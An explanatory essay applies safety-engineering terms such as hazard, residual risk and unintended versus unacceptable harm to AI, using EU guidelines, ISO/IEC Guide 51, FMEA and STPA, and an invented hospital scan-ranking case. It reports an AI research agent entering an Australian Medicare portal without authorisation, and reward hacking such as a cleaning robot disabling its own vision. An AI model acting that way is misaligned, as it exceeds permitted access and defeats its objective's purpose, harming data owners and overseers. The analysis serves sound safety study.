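# Unintended harm and acceptable residual risk in AI safety engineering

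## What safety engineers mean by harm, risk and safe

Safety engineering is the discipline of working out how a machine, building or piece of software could hurt people, and making that less likely. Engineers developed its methods on systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, and researchers and regulators now apply them to artificial intelligence. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by Europe's High-Level Expert Group on AI, asks developers to minimise "unintentional and unexpected harm" and to prevent "unacceptable harm", but defines neither term.

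A developer who tries to follow that sentence has to answer several questions. Does a harm count as unintentional if the developer foresaw it? How bad or how likely does a harm have to be before it is unacceptable? Is it enough to minimise a harm that is both unintentional and unacceptable?

The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 with 52 experts from 28 countries, and the final guidelines appeared in April 2019 after more than 500 comments on the first draft. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, stresses that the guidelines are voluntary. The experts wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha explains that they included "robust" because AI systems can cause unintentional harm even when the people behind them mean well. In a later passage on general safety, the experts ask for the minimisation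 of "unintended consequences and errors". This is slightly different from minimising harm, because an unintended consequence can be welcome and many errors hurt no one.

Later official versions left out the word "unacceptable". In its web summary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's requirements, the Commission wrote only that unintentional harm should be "minimized and prevented". When the experts turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), they kept "unintentional and unexpected harm" and asked developers to prevent it "where possible". In *Recital 27*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, lawmakers referred to the guidelines, shortened the point to "minimise unintended harm" and described the group's principles as non-binding.

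The demand to prevent unacceptable harm sets a limit, however vague, because it implies that some harms must not happen at all. Changing it to a demand to prevent harm where possible removes that limit and requires only effort. The checklist also leaves the missing definitions to the developer. One of the questions in *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* is whether the team has defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each specific use.

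### From hazard to harm

Much of the vocabulary of harm, risk and safety is already defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), a fifteen-page document usually known as Guide 51, which is not specific to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards, so that a committee working on ladders and one working on pacemakers can use the same word to mean the same thing. ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed the Guide in July 2025, so the 2014 definitions still stand.

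The definitions are easiest to understand as a chain. The first link, software that misclassifies a "slow down" traffic sign in fog, is an example from Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025). The rest of the right-hand column is invented to fit the Guide's terms.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | A self-driving car in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The software misreads "slow down" signs in fog |
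| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards | The car, with a passenger inside, approaches such a sign on a foggy road |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The software misreads the sign and the car enters a bend too fast |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The car leaves the road and the passenger breaks an arm |

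The chain can stop before it leads to harm, for example if the fog lifts or the passenger brakes in time. The 1999 edition of the Guide used the term "harmful event" where the current edition uses "hazardous event". The new term is better because such an event can pass without hurting anybody.

Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC breaks the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A simple way to put these together is to multiply them:

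probability of harm = (chance of exposure) × (chance of the event, given exposure) × (chance that nobody averts the harm, given the event)

Suppose the car meets a "slow down" sign in fog on one trip in 100, the software misreads the sign on one in 1,000 of those trips, and nobody averts the crash in one of every ten misreadings. The probability of a crash is then one in a million per trip. Each factor can be reduced separately. Keeping the car off the road in fog lowers the exposure, a better camera makes misreadings rarer, and an alert driver catches more of them. A lower top speed may prevent few crashes but still reduce the risk by making each one less severe.

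Habli describes risk, in the technical sense, as the product of likelihood and severity, whereas Guide 51 uses the word "combination". If risk is a product, one chance in a thousand of killing one person is the same risk as one chance in a million of killing a thousand people, because both come to 0.001 expected deaths. The word "combination" allows someone to treat the second as worse.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures have been taken to reduce it. A measure may be a guard, a warning or, preferably, what the Guide calls inherently safe design, which means changing the design itself to remove a hazard or lower a risk. In the fog example, a better camera might make misreadings ten times rarer, leaving a residual probability of one crash in ten million trips. The remaining risk is called residual whether or not it is low enough to be acceptable.

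The estimate also has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, not just intended use. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines intended use as use in line with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with the way people generally use such products. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour, including that of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. A supplier therefore cannot exclude a risk from the estimate by writing "do not use in fog" in the manual if drivers will predictably use the car in fog anyway. The definition on the European Commission's page for *Article 3* of the AI Act adds a source of misuse that is not in Guide 51's 2014 definition, namely interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

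### What "safe" promises

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A product can be safe under this definition even if its makers know of several ways it might injure someone, as long as the risk of each is tolerable.

A risk is tolerable when people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society. An engineer can estimate how often a camera will misread a sign, but can't learn what a society accepts by measuring the camera. The Guide uses "risk analysis" for identifying hazards and estimating the risk, and "risk evaluation" for determining whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. It calls the two together "risk assessment", a convenient term that makes it easy to forget that risk evaluation depends on a value judgement.

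A product can therefore stop being safe without changing. Most people once accepted cars without seat belts, but few would accept a new one today. ISO/IEC calls for the tolerable level of risk to be reviewed, especially when advances in technology or knowledge make further improvements affordable. What counts as safe also depends on where a product is used. An employer can train workers and require protective equipment, but nobody can do the same for a family using a similar machine at home.

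In a note to the definition, the Guide treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms. British safety regulators, however, use "tolerable" only for risks between the broadly acceptable and the unacceptable, so a reader who moves between British and international documents has to check which meaning is intended.

The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. ISO/IEC calls this a misunderstanding, because some level of risk is inherent in products and systems. The Guide advises standards committees to avoid the word as a label wherever it adds nothing, and to name the objective instead. A "safety helmet" should be a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" should be a "slip resistant floor-covering". "Slip resistant" identifies the hazard the maker has dealt with, and anyone can test the claim, whereas "safe" suggests that the floor also will not catch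 fire or give off fumes. A phrase like "safe AI" is misleading in the same way, but over a wider range of hazards.

In correcting the public's understanding of "safe", however, the Guide describes it as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which does not quite match its own formal definition. A hazard that nobody has recognised can carry an intolerable risk, and so can a recognised hazard that is very unlikely to cause harm but would kill thousands of people if it did. Only the formal definition covers both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for AI.

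### Carrying the definitions over to AI

Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, stays close to the formal version and defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli credits the underlying idea to William Lowrance, whose 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk* is a founding work on the subject. The definition is based on the assumption that complex technologies are rarely, if ever, absolutely safe, so requiring the absence of all risk would rule out nearly everything. Because the definition concerns "the use of AI", Habli treats safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, including the other software, the hardware, the people who act on the output and the pressures they work under, so a model considered apart from any use is neither safe nor unsafe in this sense.

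EU lawmakers took the AI Act's definition of risk almost word for word from the standards tradition, but none of the Act's 68 definitions is for harm. The closest is the definition of a "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, much as Guide 51 would. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a recruitment program that unlawfully screens out older applicants could therefore be a serious incident under the Act, even though it isn't harm by the Guide's definition unless someone's health suffers as a result.

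According to Habli, system safety began with physical damage, above all to human health, and only more recently took in psychological health and the environment. Habli is wary of stretching "harm" to cover every social and political wrong, such as misinformation or threats to democratic institutions. He considers these wrongs serious whatever they are called, and thinks safety engineers should take them into account where they are causally relevant. That seems a sensible compromise, but unlike Guide 51, it leaves the boundary of "harm" open.

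Habli also identifies two features of AI that strain the established methods. One is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and the concrete specification that developers build to. A pressure valve's specification gives the pressure at which it must open, and an inspector can check whether it does. "Classify traffic signs in all weather conditions" leaves open how much fog or snow counts, and what the software should do when a sign is barely visible. Without answers to such questions, engineers cannot write the safety requirements against which to test the system. The problem is much worse with general-purpose models such as large language models, whose developers, Habli writes, often deliberately avoid tying them to a defined purpose or context. Engineers then struggle even to list the hazards, in the Guide's terms, because they cannot say which outputs are wrong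 without some agreement on which are right.

The other feature is opacity. Developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data, and nobody writes out the rules it uses to produce an output. Habli gives the example of a language model that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The cause might be promotional marketing material somewhere in its training data, which can be difficult to trace. With a conventional machine, an engineer can often work out what failure a worn part will cause and then estimate its probability. An engineer can rarely do this with an opaque model. Estimating likelihood accurately is even harder for a hospital or company that adopts someone else's general-purpose model, because it usually lacks the necessary access to the model and its data.

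Habli considers traditional hazard-based analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with a single, specific purpose.

### The hospital example

The following invented case is of that narrower kind. A hospital uses software that ranks medical scans by urgency, so that radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, look at the most urgent ones first. The company that developed the software and put it on the market is called the provider in European law.

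The harm is injury to a patient whose treatment starts too late, for example because a scan showing a brain bleed went unread for hours. The hazard is that the software may give an urgent scan a low rank. A patient with an urgent condition is in a hazardous situation while their scan waits in a queue ordered by the software. A hazardous event occurs if the software ranks that scan too low. Whether injury follows depends on factors such as how long the queue is and whether a doctor on the ward notices the symptoms and telephones.

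The software ranks 20,000 scans a year, 200 of which show an urgent condition. Before release, the provider ran it on a test set containing 300 urgent scans, and it flagged them all.

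## Why unintended harm and unacceptable harm are different categories

Suppose the hospital starts using the software and, some months later, it ranks a scan showing a brain bleed near the bottom of the queue. The patient waits for hours and suffers lasting damage. Nobody at the provider or the hospital wanted this, so the harm was unintended. Whether it was also unacceptable is a separate question that their motives can't settle. The answer depends on how likely such an error was, what it would have taken to make it rarer, and what patients gained from the software.

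Calling a harm "unintended" describes how it came about, while calling it "unacceptable" means judging that nobody should have taken the risk of causing it. A harm can therefore be unintended, unacceptable, both or neither.

### Four combinations

| | The risk is acceptable | The risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intends the harm** | A surgeon cuts into a patient who has agreed to the operation | A technician with a grudge alters the software so that urgent scans sink in the queue |
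| **Nobody intends the harm** | The software ranks a scan of a broken wrist slightly too low, and the patient is in pain for ten minutes longer before a radiologist corrects it | An image file arrives damaged, the software puts it last, and a patient with a brain bleed waits overnight, although a cheap check would have sent unreadable files to a doctor |

A surgeon's incision is an intentional injury. People accept it because the patient has agreed to it and expects the benefit of the operation to outweigh the harm of the cut. Without the patient's consent, the same intentional cut would ordinarily be an assault.

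The two cases in the bottom row come from the same software, and nobody intended either. They differ in how bad the harm is and how much work it would have taken to prevent. The hospital might need a second radiologist watching the queue all day to catch every brief misranking, but an engineer could write the check for unreadable files in an afternoon.

"Acceptable" here describes the risk of the patient's extra ten minutes of pain, which the hospital accepted before anyone knew which patient would be affected. The pain itself is still a harm, and the hospital should record it and apologise. Likewise, "unacceptable harm" in the European guidelines is best read as harm whose risk nobody should have taken.

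The two distinctions are related because most intended harm is unacceptable, and the exceptions, such as surgery and self-defence, need consent or some other strong justification. That may be why people so easily make the mistake of assuming that if nobody meant any harm, nobody did anything wrong. The damaged image file shows why this doesn't follow.

Minimising a harm that is both unintentional and unacceptable is not enough, though the guidelines leave this question open. The requirement to prevent unacceptable harm is stricter than the requirement to minimise unintended harm, and it applies whatever anyone intended. A provider that halved the number of lost files would still have failed to prevent unacceptable harm.

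### Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable harm

A harm is unintended if the people responsible did not aim at it, even if they knew it would happen. Every scan that the software moves up the queue pushes others down, so the provider foresees from the start that some patients with minor conditions will be harmed by a longer wait.

Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly darker images, and the software ranks them badly. The provider never thought of this, but a competent engineer could have predicted it by asking what would happen when a hospital changed its equipment. The harm was therefore unforeseen but foreseeable. A harm is unforeseeable if no reasonable inquiry at the time could have revealed it. This would be the case if the software misranked patients with a disease that no doctor had yet described.

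A harm is foreseeable if people ought to have anticipated it, and that standard changes as knowledge spreads. After one hospital publishes a report about the darker images, other providers can no longer claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote the classic account of why people fail to see what their actions will lead to, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). "Unanticipated" is narrower than "unintended", because it leaves out side effects that people see coming. Merton also warned readers not to assume that an unanticipated consequence must be a bad one. He gave five reasons for the failure:

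- **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge they would need. Merton pointed out that knowledge costs time and effort, so people also have to decide how much of it to gather before they act.
- **Error.** People often assume that what worked before will work again, as the provider did with the new scanner.
- **"Imperious immediacy of interest."** Someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider the others. A provider racing to release its software before a competitor might behave like this.
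- **Basic values.** People sometimes feel bound to do a thing whatever follows from it.
- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes the behaviour it was about. If the provider announces that the software catches every urgent scan, radiologists may stop checking the bottom of the queue, and more of its errors will go uncorrected.

Of these, only ignorance comes close to being an excuse, and then only when finding out would have been unreasonably difficult.

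Philosophers have long argued over a different distinction, between harm that someone aims at and harm that they merely foresee. This distinction matters morally under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In the doctrine's usual modern form, a person may perform an act with both good and bad effects if four conditions hold. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must aim only at the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

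In the standard example, one bomber pilot attacks a weapons factory, knowing that civilians who live nearby will die, and another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Even if both raids kill the same number of people, the doctrine forbids the second and may permit the first. The hospital software resembles the factory raid because the longer waits for patients with minor conditions are a side effect, not the means of getting urgent scans read first. If all those patients gave up and went home, doctors would still read the urgent scans first.

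Henry Sidgwick gave the classic objection in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that, for exact moral discussion, every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable should count as intended. The civilians near the factory die just as the others do, and the pilot knew they would. A person shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by focusing on the pleasant part of a plan. English criminal law is partly consistent with this view. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, a jury in a murder case may find that a defendant intended to kill or seriously injure someone if that result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

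Defenders of the doctrine reply that an aim affects what a person does next. If the civilians leave before the raid, the pilot attacking the factory carries on as planned, but the pilot attacking morale has to look for other civilians. Thomas Nagel argued similarly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that someone who aims at an evil lets it guide their actions and adjusts them until it comes about. Defenders can also point out that the doctrine never excused foreseen harm automatically, since the fourth condition still requires the good to be worth the harm.

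Sidgwick's objection is the more important consideration for a company that supplies AI. A provider that knew its software would lose damaged files, and could have fixed this in an afternoon, gains very little by showing that it didn't want anyone to be hurt. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions bear mainly on how to judge the person, and much less on whether the act was permissible. Still, the defenders are right that people who aim at harm behave differently from people who only foresee it, and engineers have to plan for that difference.

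### Errors and harm

The European guidelines also ask developers to minimise "unintended consequences and errors", as if the two belonged together. The psychologist James Reason gave a way to separate them in *Human Error* (1990). For Reason, a person makes an error when a planned series of actions fails to achieve what they wanted, and the failure isn't just bad luck.

Sometimes the plan is good and the person carries it out badly. Reason calls this a slip if attention fails, as when a technician attaches a scan to the wrong patient's record, and a lapse if memory fails, as when the technician forgets to restart the software after maintenance. A mistake, in Reason's sense, is a faulty plan, which people may carry out perfectly. For example, the provider might train the software to predict how soon doctors opened each scan in the past, because it assumes that doctors open urgent scans first.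 If doctors instead opened scans first for whichever ward telephoned most often, the software will learn to favour that ward, even if every engineer did exactly what the plan required.

Reason separates all of these from violations, which are deliberate departures from safe procedures. A radiologist who skips the last check of the queue to get home intends to skip it but doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

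An error need not hurt anybody. For example, a technician may notice a wrong record and correct it before a doctor opens the scan. A system can also do harm while working exactly as its designer specified. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over and still meet its specification in full. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. The paper points out that a badly chosen objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more training would not prevent the damage.

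In Reason's terms, the robot's designer made a mistake. A slip, or error of execution, can do just as much harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, attributes the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft to a single missing hyphen. A developer will overlook the vase by counting only slips, and the scan on the wrong record by counting only harms. Somebody may fail to notice a scan like that next time.

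### What counts as an AI accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to establish the meaning of "accident" in AI research, but it defines the term in three different ways. In the abstract, accidents are "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In the introduction, they are the same behaviour, arising when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. In the overview, an accident occurs when a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

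The definitions differ on whether an accident requires someone to be at fault. Poor design and carelessness are faults, but a harmful surprise can happen to a careful designer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes accidents as failures that occur even though developers follow reasonable safety practices. The lost image file is clearly an accident if accidents come from poor design, but arguably not if they happen only to developers who took reasonable care. So a company that calls an event an accident may seem to be commenting only on its intentions, while its audience also hears a claim about whether it was careful. It would be clearer to make the two claims separately.

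They also disagree about whether the harm has to be unexpected or merely unintended, which matters for behaviour that a system learns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the usual software safety methods rely on a control structure that people program explicitly, whereas a machine-learning system learns its own. The system can therefore behave in ways that nobody programmed.

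Amodei and colleagues suggested that an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might disable its own vision, or cover the messes with something it can't see through. They called this reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to maximise its formal objective while defeating the objective's purpose. No designer wants such behaviour, so it's clearly unintended. In 2016 it might also have been unexpected, but a developer who trains a system by reward today should expect some of it, because the warning has been public for ten years. If accidents had to be unexpected, a behaviour would stop counting as an accident once researchers understood it well enough to predict it. Requiring only that accidents be unintended avoids this problem.

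The requirement that the designer had a task in mind is also awkward. It suits a cleaning robot but is a much poorer fit for a general-purpose language model, whose developers, as Habli observed, often avoid tying it to a defined purpose. When such a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, the task often comes from a user the developers never meet.

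*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original 2016 problems with cases from real use, focusing on aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address. The 2016 plan was to sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and the 2024 paper adds in brackets that this means the "technical AI design" process. The addition seems fair. The 2016 list covers side effects, reward hacking, oversight that is too expensive to do often, dangerous experiments during learning, and conditions that differ from those in training. If a hospital installed AI software without telling ward staff how it works, patients could be harmed, but the failure would be hard to place on that list.

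It is therefore better to define unintended harm by what the people responsible were trying to do. Whether the harm was a surprise and whether anyone was at fault are separate questions in each case.

### Whose intention counts

A claim about whether a harm was intended is incomplete unless it names a person, because several people may contribute to the same misranked scan. A doctor might exaggerate one patient's symptoms on the request form so that a radiologist reads the scan sooner, which pushes more urgent patients down the queue. That doctor wants to help a patient and gives little thought to the others. An outsider who breaks into the hospital's network and scrambles the queue wants to do damage. The provider intends no harm in either case, so even the harm the attacker intended is unintended by the provider.

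An AI system's own goals, if it has any, don't turn an unintended harm into an intended one in the sense used here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides dangers partly by intent. In misuse, people deliberately cause harm. In misalignment, an AI system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. In an accident, people or AI systems cause harm without realising what will follow. To apply the word "knowingly", an investigator would have to establish what the model represented about its developer's wishes when it acted, and current methods give only partial access to that. Even if the investigator could establish this, the people who built and released the system would still be responsible for it.

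They do matter for prevention, though. When an engineer blocks one route to a goal, an agent pursuing that goal may try another. In that respect it behaves more like an intruder than like a worn valve, which doesn't adapt to the engineer's fix.

### Safety and security

Engineers usually treat unintended harm as a safety problem and malicious harm as a security problem because, as defenders of double effect argued, someone who aims at harm keeps adjusting until it happens. In the earlier example of the self-driving car, the software misread one foggy sign in 1,000. That rate is useful because fog doesn't adapt to the camera's weaknesses. A vandal who discovers that a particular sticker makes the software misread a sign can put that sticker on every sign along a road, and the old rate then no longer measures the risk. Safety engineers can often learn from past failure rates, but security engineers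 have to consider what a capable opponent could do, including things that nobody has done yet.

Amodei and colleagues used the same division. They listed security, privacy and fairness among the concerns they supported, then set security aside to write about accidents.

The boundary between safety and security is hard to maintain because Guide 51 treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of safety. The doctor who exaggerates symptoms isn't an attacker. If another doctor does the same thing for a bribe, it looks more like a security problem, yet the provider's best defence in both cases may be to compare the request form with the patient's record. Researchers have also widened the field of AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that includes "systemic safety", which covers, among other things, cybersecurity threats that AI makes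 worse.

Autonomous agents blur the boundary further because they can carry out what looks like an attack that no person intended. Cory Alpert's *Hostile acts without intent* (Lowy Institute, 2026) argues that such systems "separate human intent from effect". Governments normally infer an adversary's intentions from an intrusion. That inference fails if no person chose the intrusion, and in a military crisis leaders might have only minutes to work out whether it was an accident or an attack.

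### The Medicare breach

Alpert was writing about an incident on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI's reviewers found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

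OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the event, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day.

There is little dispute that the breaches of government websites were unintended. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they were accidental, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Alpert likewise saw no sign that OpenAI or the American government had ordered the intrusion. It is much harder to argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. Officials at Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote in the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber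 incident* (2026) that incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago". A company that gives a capable agent a research task without its usual safeguards can foresee that the agent may go too far in looking for answers, even if nobody can predict which website it will enter.

The breach also showed what can happen when an event fits neither safety nor security. OpenAI reported it as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's cybersecurity staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, Information Age reported from documents tabled in parliament. PM&C concluded that the government's procedures for malicious cyber activity were well designed and well tested, but not intended for identifying and responding to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were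 unsure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" and, in the same remarks, "minor in terms of direct implications" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). If the harm was minor, he must have been calling something other than the harm unacceptable.

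He may have meant the delay, but that can't be the whole explanation. In September he had complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and PM&C later called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. Kwon conceded that the company's response was "not good enough". At the same hearing, Pearlman reported, Dave Orr of Anthropic, a rival AI company, said his firm would have notified the government within days. But Albanese also said that the incident "can't be allowed to happen again", and earlier disclosure would not have authorized the agent to enter the portal.

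Another possibility is that the intrusion was wrong in itself. A stranger who lets himself into a house, reads the letters on the table and leaves everything as he found it has still wronged the owner, because the owner did not consent. A surgeon who operates on someone who has refused wrongs the patient for the same reason. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

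Albanese said the minor effects did not make the issue less serious, because "in other areas there might be more serious implications". An agent that can enter a statistics portal without permission might also enter a system that holds patients' records or controls equipment. On this view, the outcome was mild partly through luck, and a good outcome doesn't make the risk acceptable. PM&C similarly saw the incident as significant less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness for more capable AI.

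Risk therefore seems the best explanation of the verdict, with the lack of permission making it worse. The episode caused hardly any harm in Guide 51's sense, since nobody's health suffered and no one reported property damage. A developer who followed the European guidelines literally and looked only for "unacceptable harm" could have missed the whole episode.

The Australian government has since accepted recommendations that could bring such cases under criminal law. Information Age reported that one suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, liability would depend on what the company did to prevent the harm, whether or not anyone there intended it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't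 know the computer was loaded". The offence's drafters will have to decide whether a breach with only minor direct effects counts as harmful conduct.

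## How unintended harm is minimised in practice

A company that has to prove it took reasonable steps to prevent a harm can point to a procedure that engineers in most safety-critical industries already follow. In Guide 51, ISO/IEC sets it out as a loop. Engineers look for hazards, estimate the risks, reduce any that are too high and then start again, since the change they have just made may have brought a new hazard with it. EU lawmakers require something similar from providers of high-risk AI systems. For the hospital software, one turn of the loop might look like this:

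1. Name the users and everyone else the system affects. Radiologists use the software, but a bad ranking injures the patients in the queue.
2. State the intended use and predict the misuse. The provider expects radiologists to read every scan the same day. A short-staffed hospital might leave the bottom of the queue until Monday.
3. List the hazards at every stage of the product's life, including installation, maintenance and disposal. Scans that arrive while a technician is updating the software, for instance, may never enter the queue.
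4. Estimate each risk and decide whether it is acceptable.
5. Reduce any risk that isn't.
6. Check that the measure worked, and record how.
7. Look for hazards that the measure itself has created, and go back to step 4 if there are any.
8. Keep watching after release, because hospitals change their scanners, their staff and the patients they treat.

The Guide's own list ends with reducing the risk, and ISO/IEC deals with checking separately. Standards for medical devices add the monitoring.

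A developer who thinks only of users can miss the main harm, so it is important to name everyone the system affects. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe considers it clear that AI risk-profiling systems played a central role. The families did not use the software themselves, but many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled how a wrong classification affects a family's finances and health, which would have led them to rules against accusing anyone without justification.

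For step 4, suppose the provider assumes that the software misranks one urgent scan in 100, and that ward doctors catch half of those errors in time. With 200 urgent scans a year, that makes two misrankings and one injured patient. ISO/IEC suggests comparing a product with similar ones, and the obvious comparison here is the hospital's old queue. If three patients a year came to harm when radiologists read scans in order of arrival, the software is an improvement. One injury a year is still unacceptable if a cheap fix would prevent it. British regulators have a rule for when to stop reducing risk, under which they weigh the cost of each further reduction against its benefit.

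### Starting from parts that break

Listing the hazards is usually the hardest step, because nobody can deliberately reduce a risk they haven't thought of. One traditional way to identify them is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military adopted in the late 1940s. An analyst goes through a system's components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects.

Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores. In the hospital, the network link that carries images from the scanner to the software could deliver a damaged file. The team might give this failure a 9 for severity, a 3 for frequency and an 8 for difficulty of detection, which makes 216 out of a possible 1,000. The team can use this number to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure risk because the scores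 are only rankings, and a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would probably have caught the damaged file that left a patient with a brain bleed waiting overnight, but FMEA is used to find ways that parts can fail, and many accidents happen without any part failing.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the legs produced false signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody included them in the software requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had decided to start it early to spread the load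 on the processor.

The sensors, the legs and the software all did what their designers specified. Leveson and Thomas argue that component-by-component analysis can't find such causes, because it assumes each part behaves the same way alone as in the whole system. It also treats failures as random events with a probability. That works for a corroding tank, but a software flaw produces the same error whenever the same conditions occur. They accept that the older assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

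### Starting from unsafe control

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, work out which control actions could lead to those losses, and ask why a controller might take them.

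Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long. The list makes the method systematic because an analyst can check every command in the system against all four.

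The hospital's software is a controller because it decides the order in which radiologists read scans. It could fail to rank a scan, give an urgent scan a low rank, rank a scan at the wrong time, or keep a low rank in place after the patient has got worse. Ranking a scan at the wrong time is the easiest of these failures to overlook, so the entry below covers it in detail.

| Part of the entry | Hospital software |
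|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment starts late |
| Hazard | H-1: A scan showing an urgent condition stays unread for more than 30 minutes [L-1] |
| Constraint | SC-1: A radiologist must read every scan showing an urgent condition within 30 minutes [H-1] |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-1: The software gives a scan a low rank before all its images have arrived [H-1] |
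| Scenario | The scanner sends images in batches. The software ranks the scan after the first batch, in which nothing looks urgent. The bleed shows only in the last batch |
| New requirement | The software must wait for the complete scan before giving it a low rank, and must rank it again if more images arrive |

Readers can use the labels in square brackets to trace each line back to the loss it concerns. The wording of the unsafe control action follows a four-part pattern from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023): the controller, the type of error, the action and the context. Thomas's example is a computer that gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving.

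Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly than Guide 51 does, to mean a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A misranking would therefore count as a cause of a hazard. They advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and never to use the word "unsafe" in describing one, because the analyst is supposed to name the specific condition that makes the system unsafe.

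In the hospital entry, the scanner sent its images, the network delivered them, and the software correctly interpreted the images it had. Nothing failed, so an analyst who asked only what could break would have had no reason to write this entry. The provider's test on 300 urgent scans would also have missed the problem if it included only complete scans.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has caught all the scenarios the older methods caught, plus many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and they cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence, so I would give that record less weight than the argument from cases like the lander. STPA also depends on somebody thinking of the right context. The four types of error prompt the analyst to ask about timing, but the analyst can't learn from them that this particular scanner sends images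 in batches.

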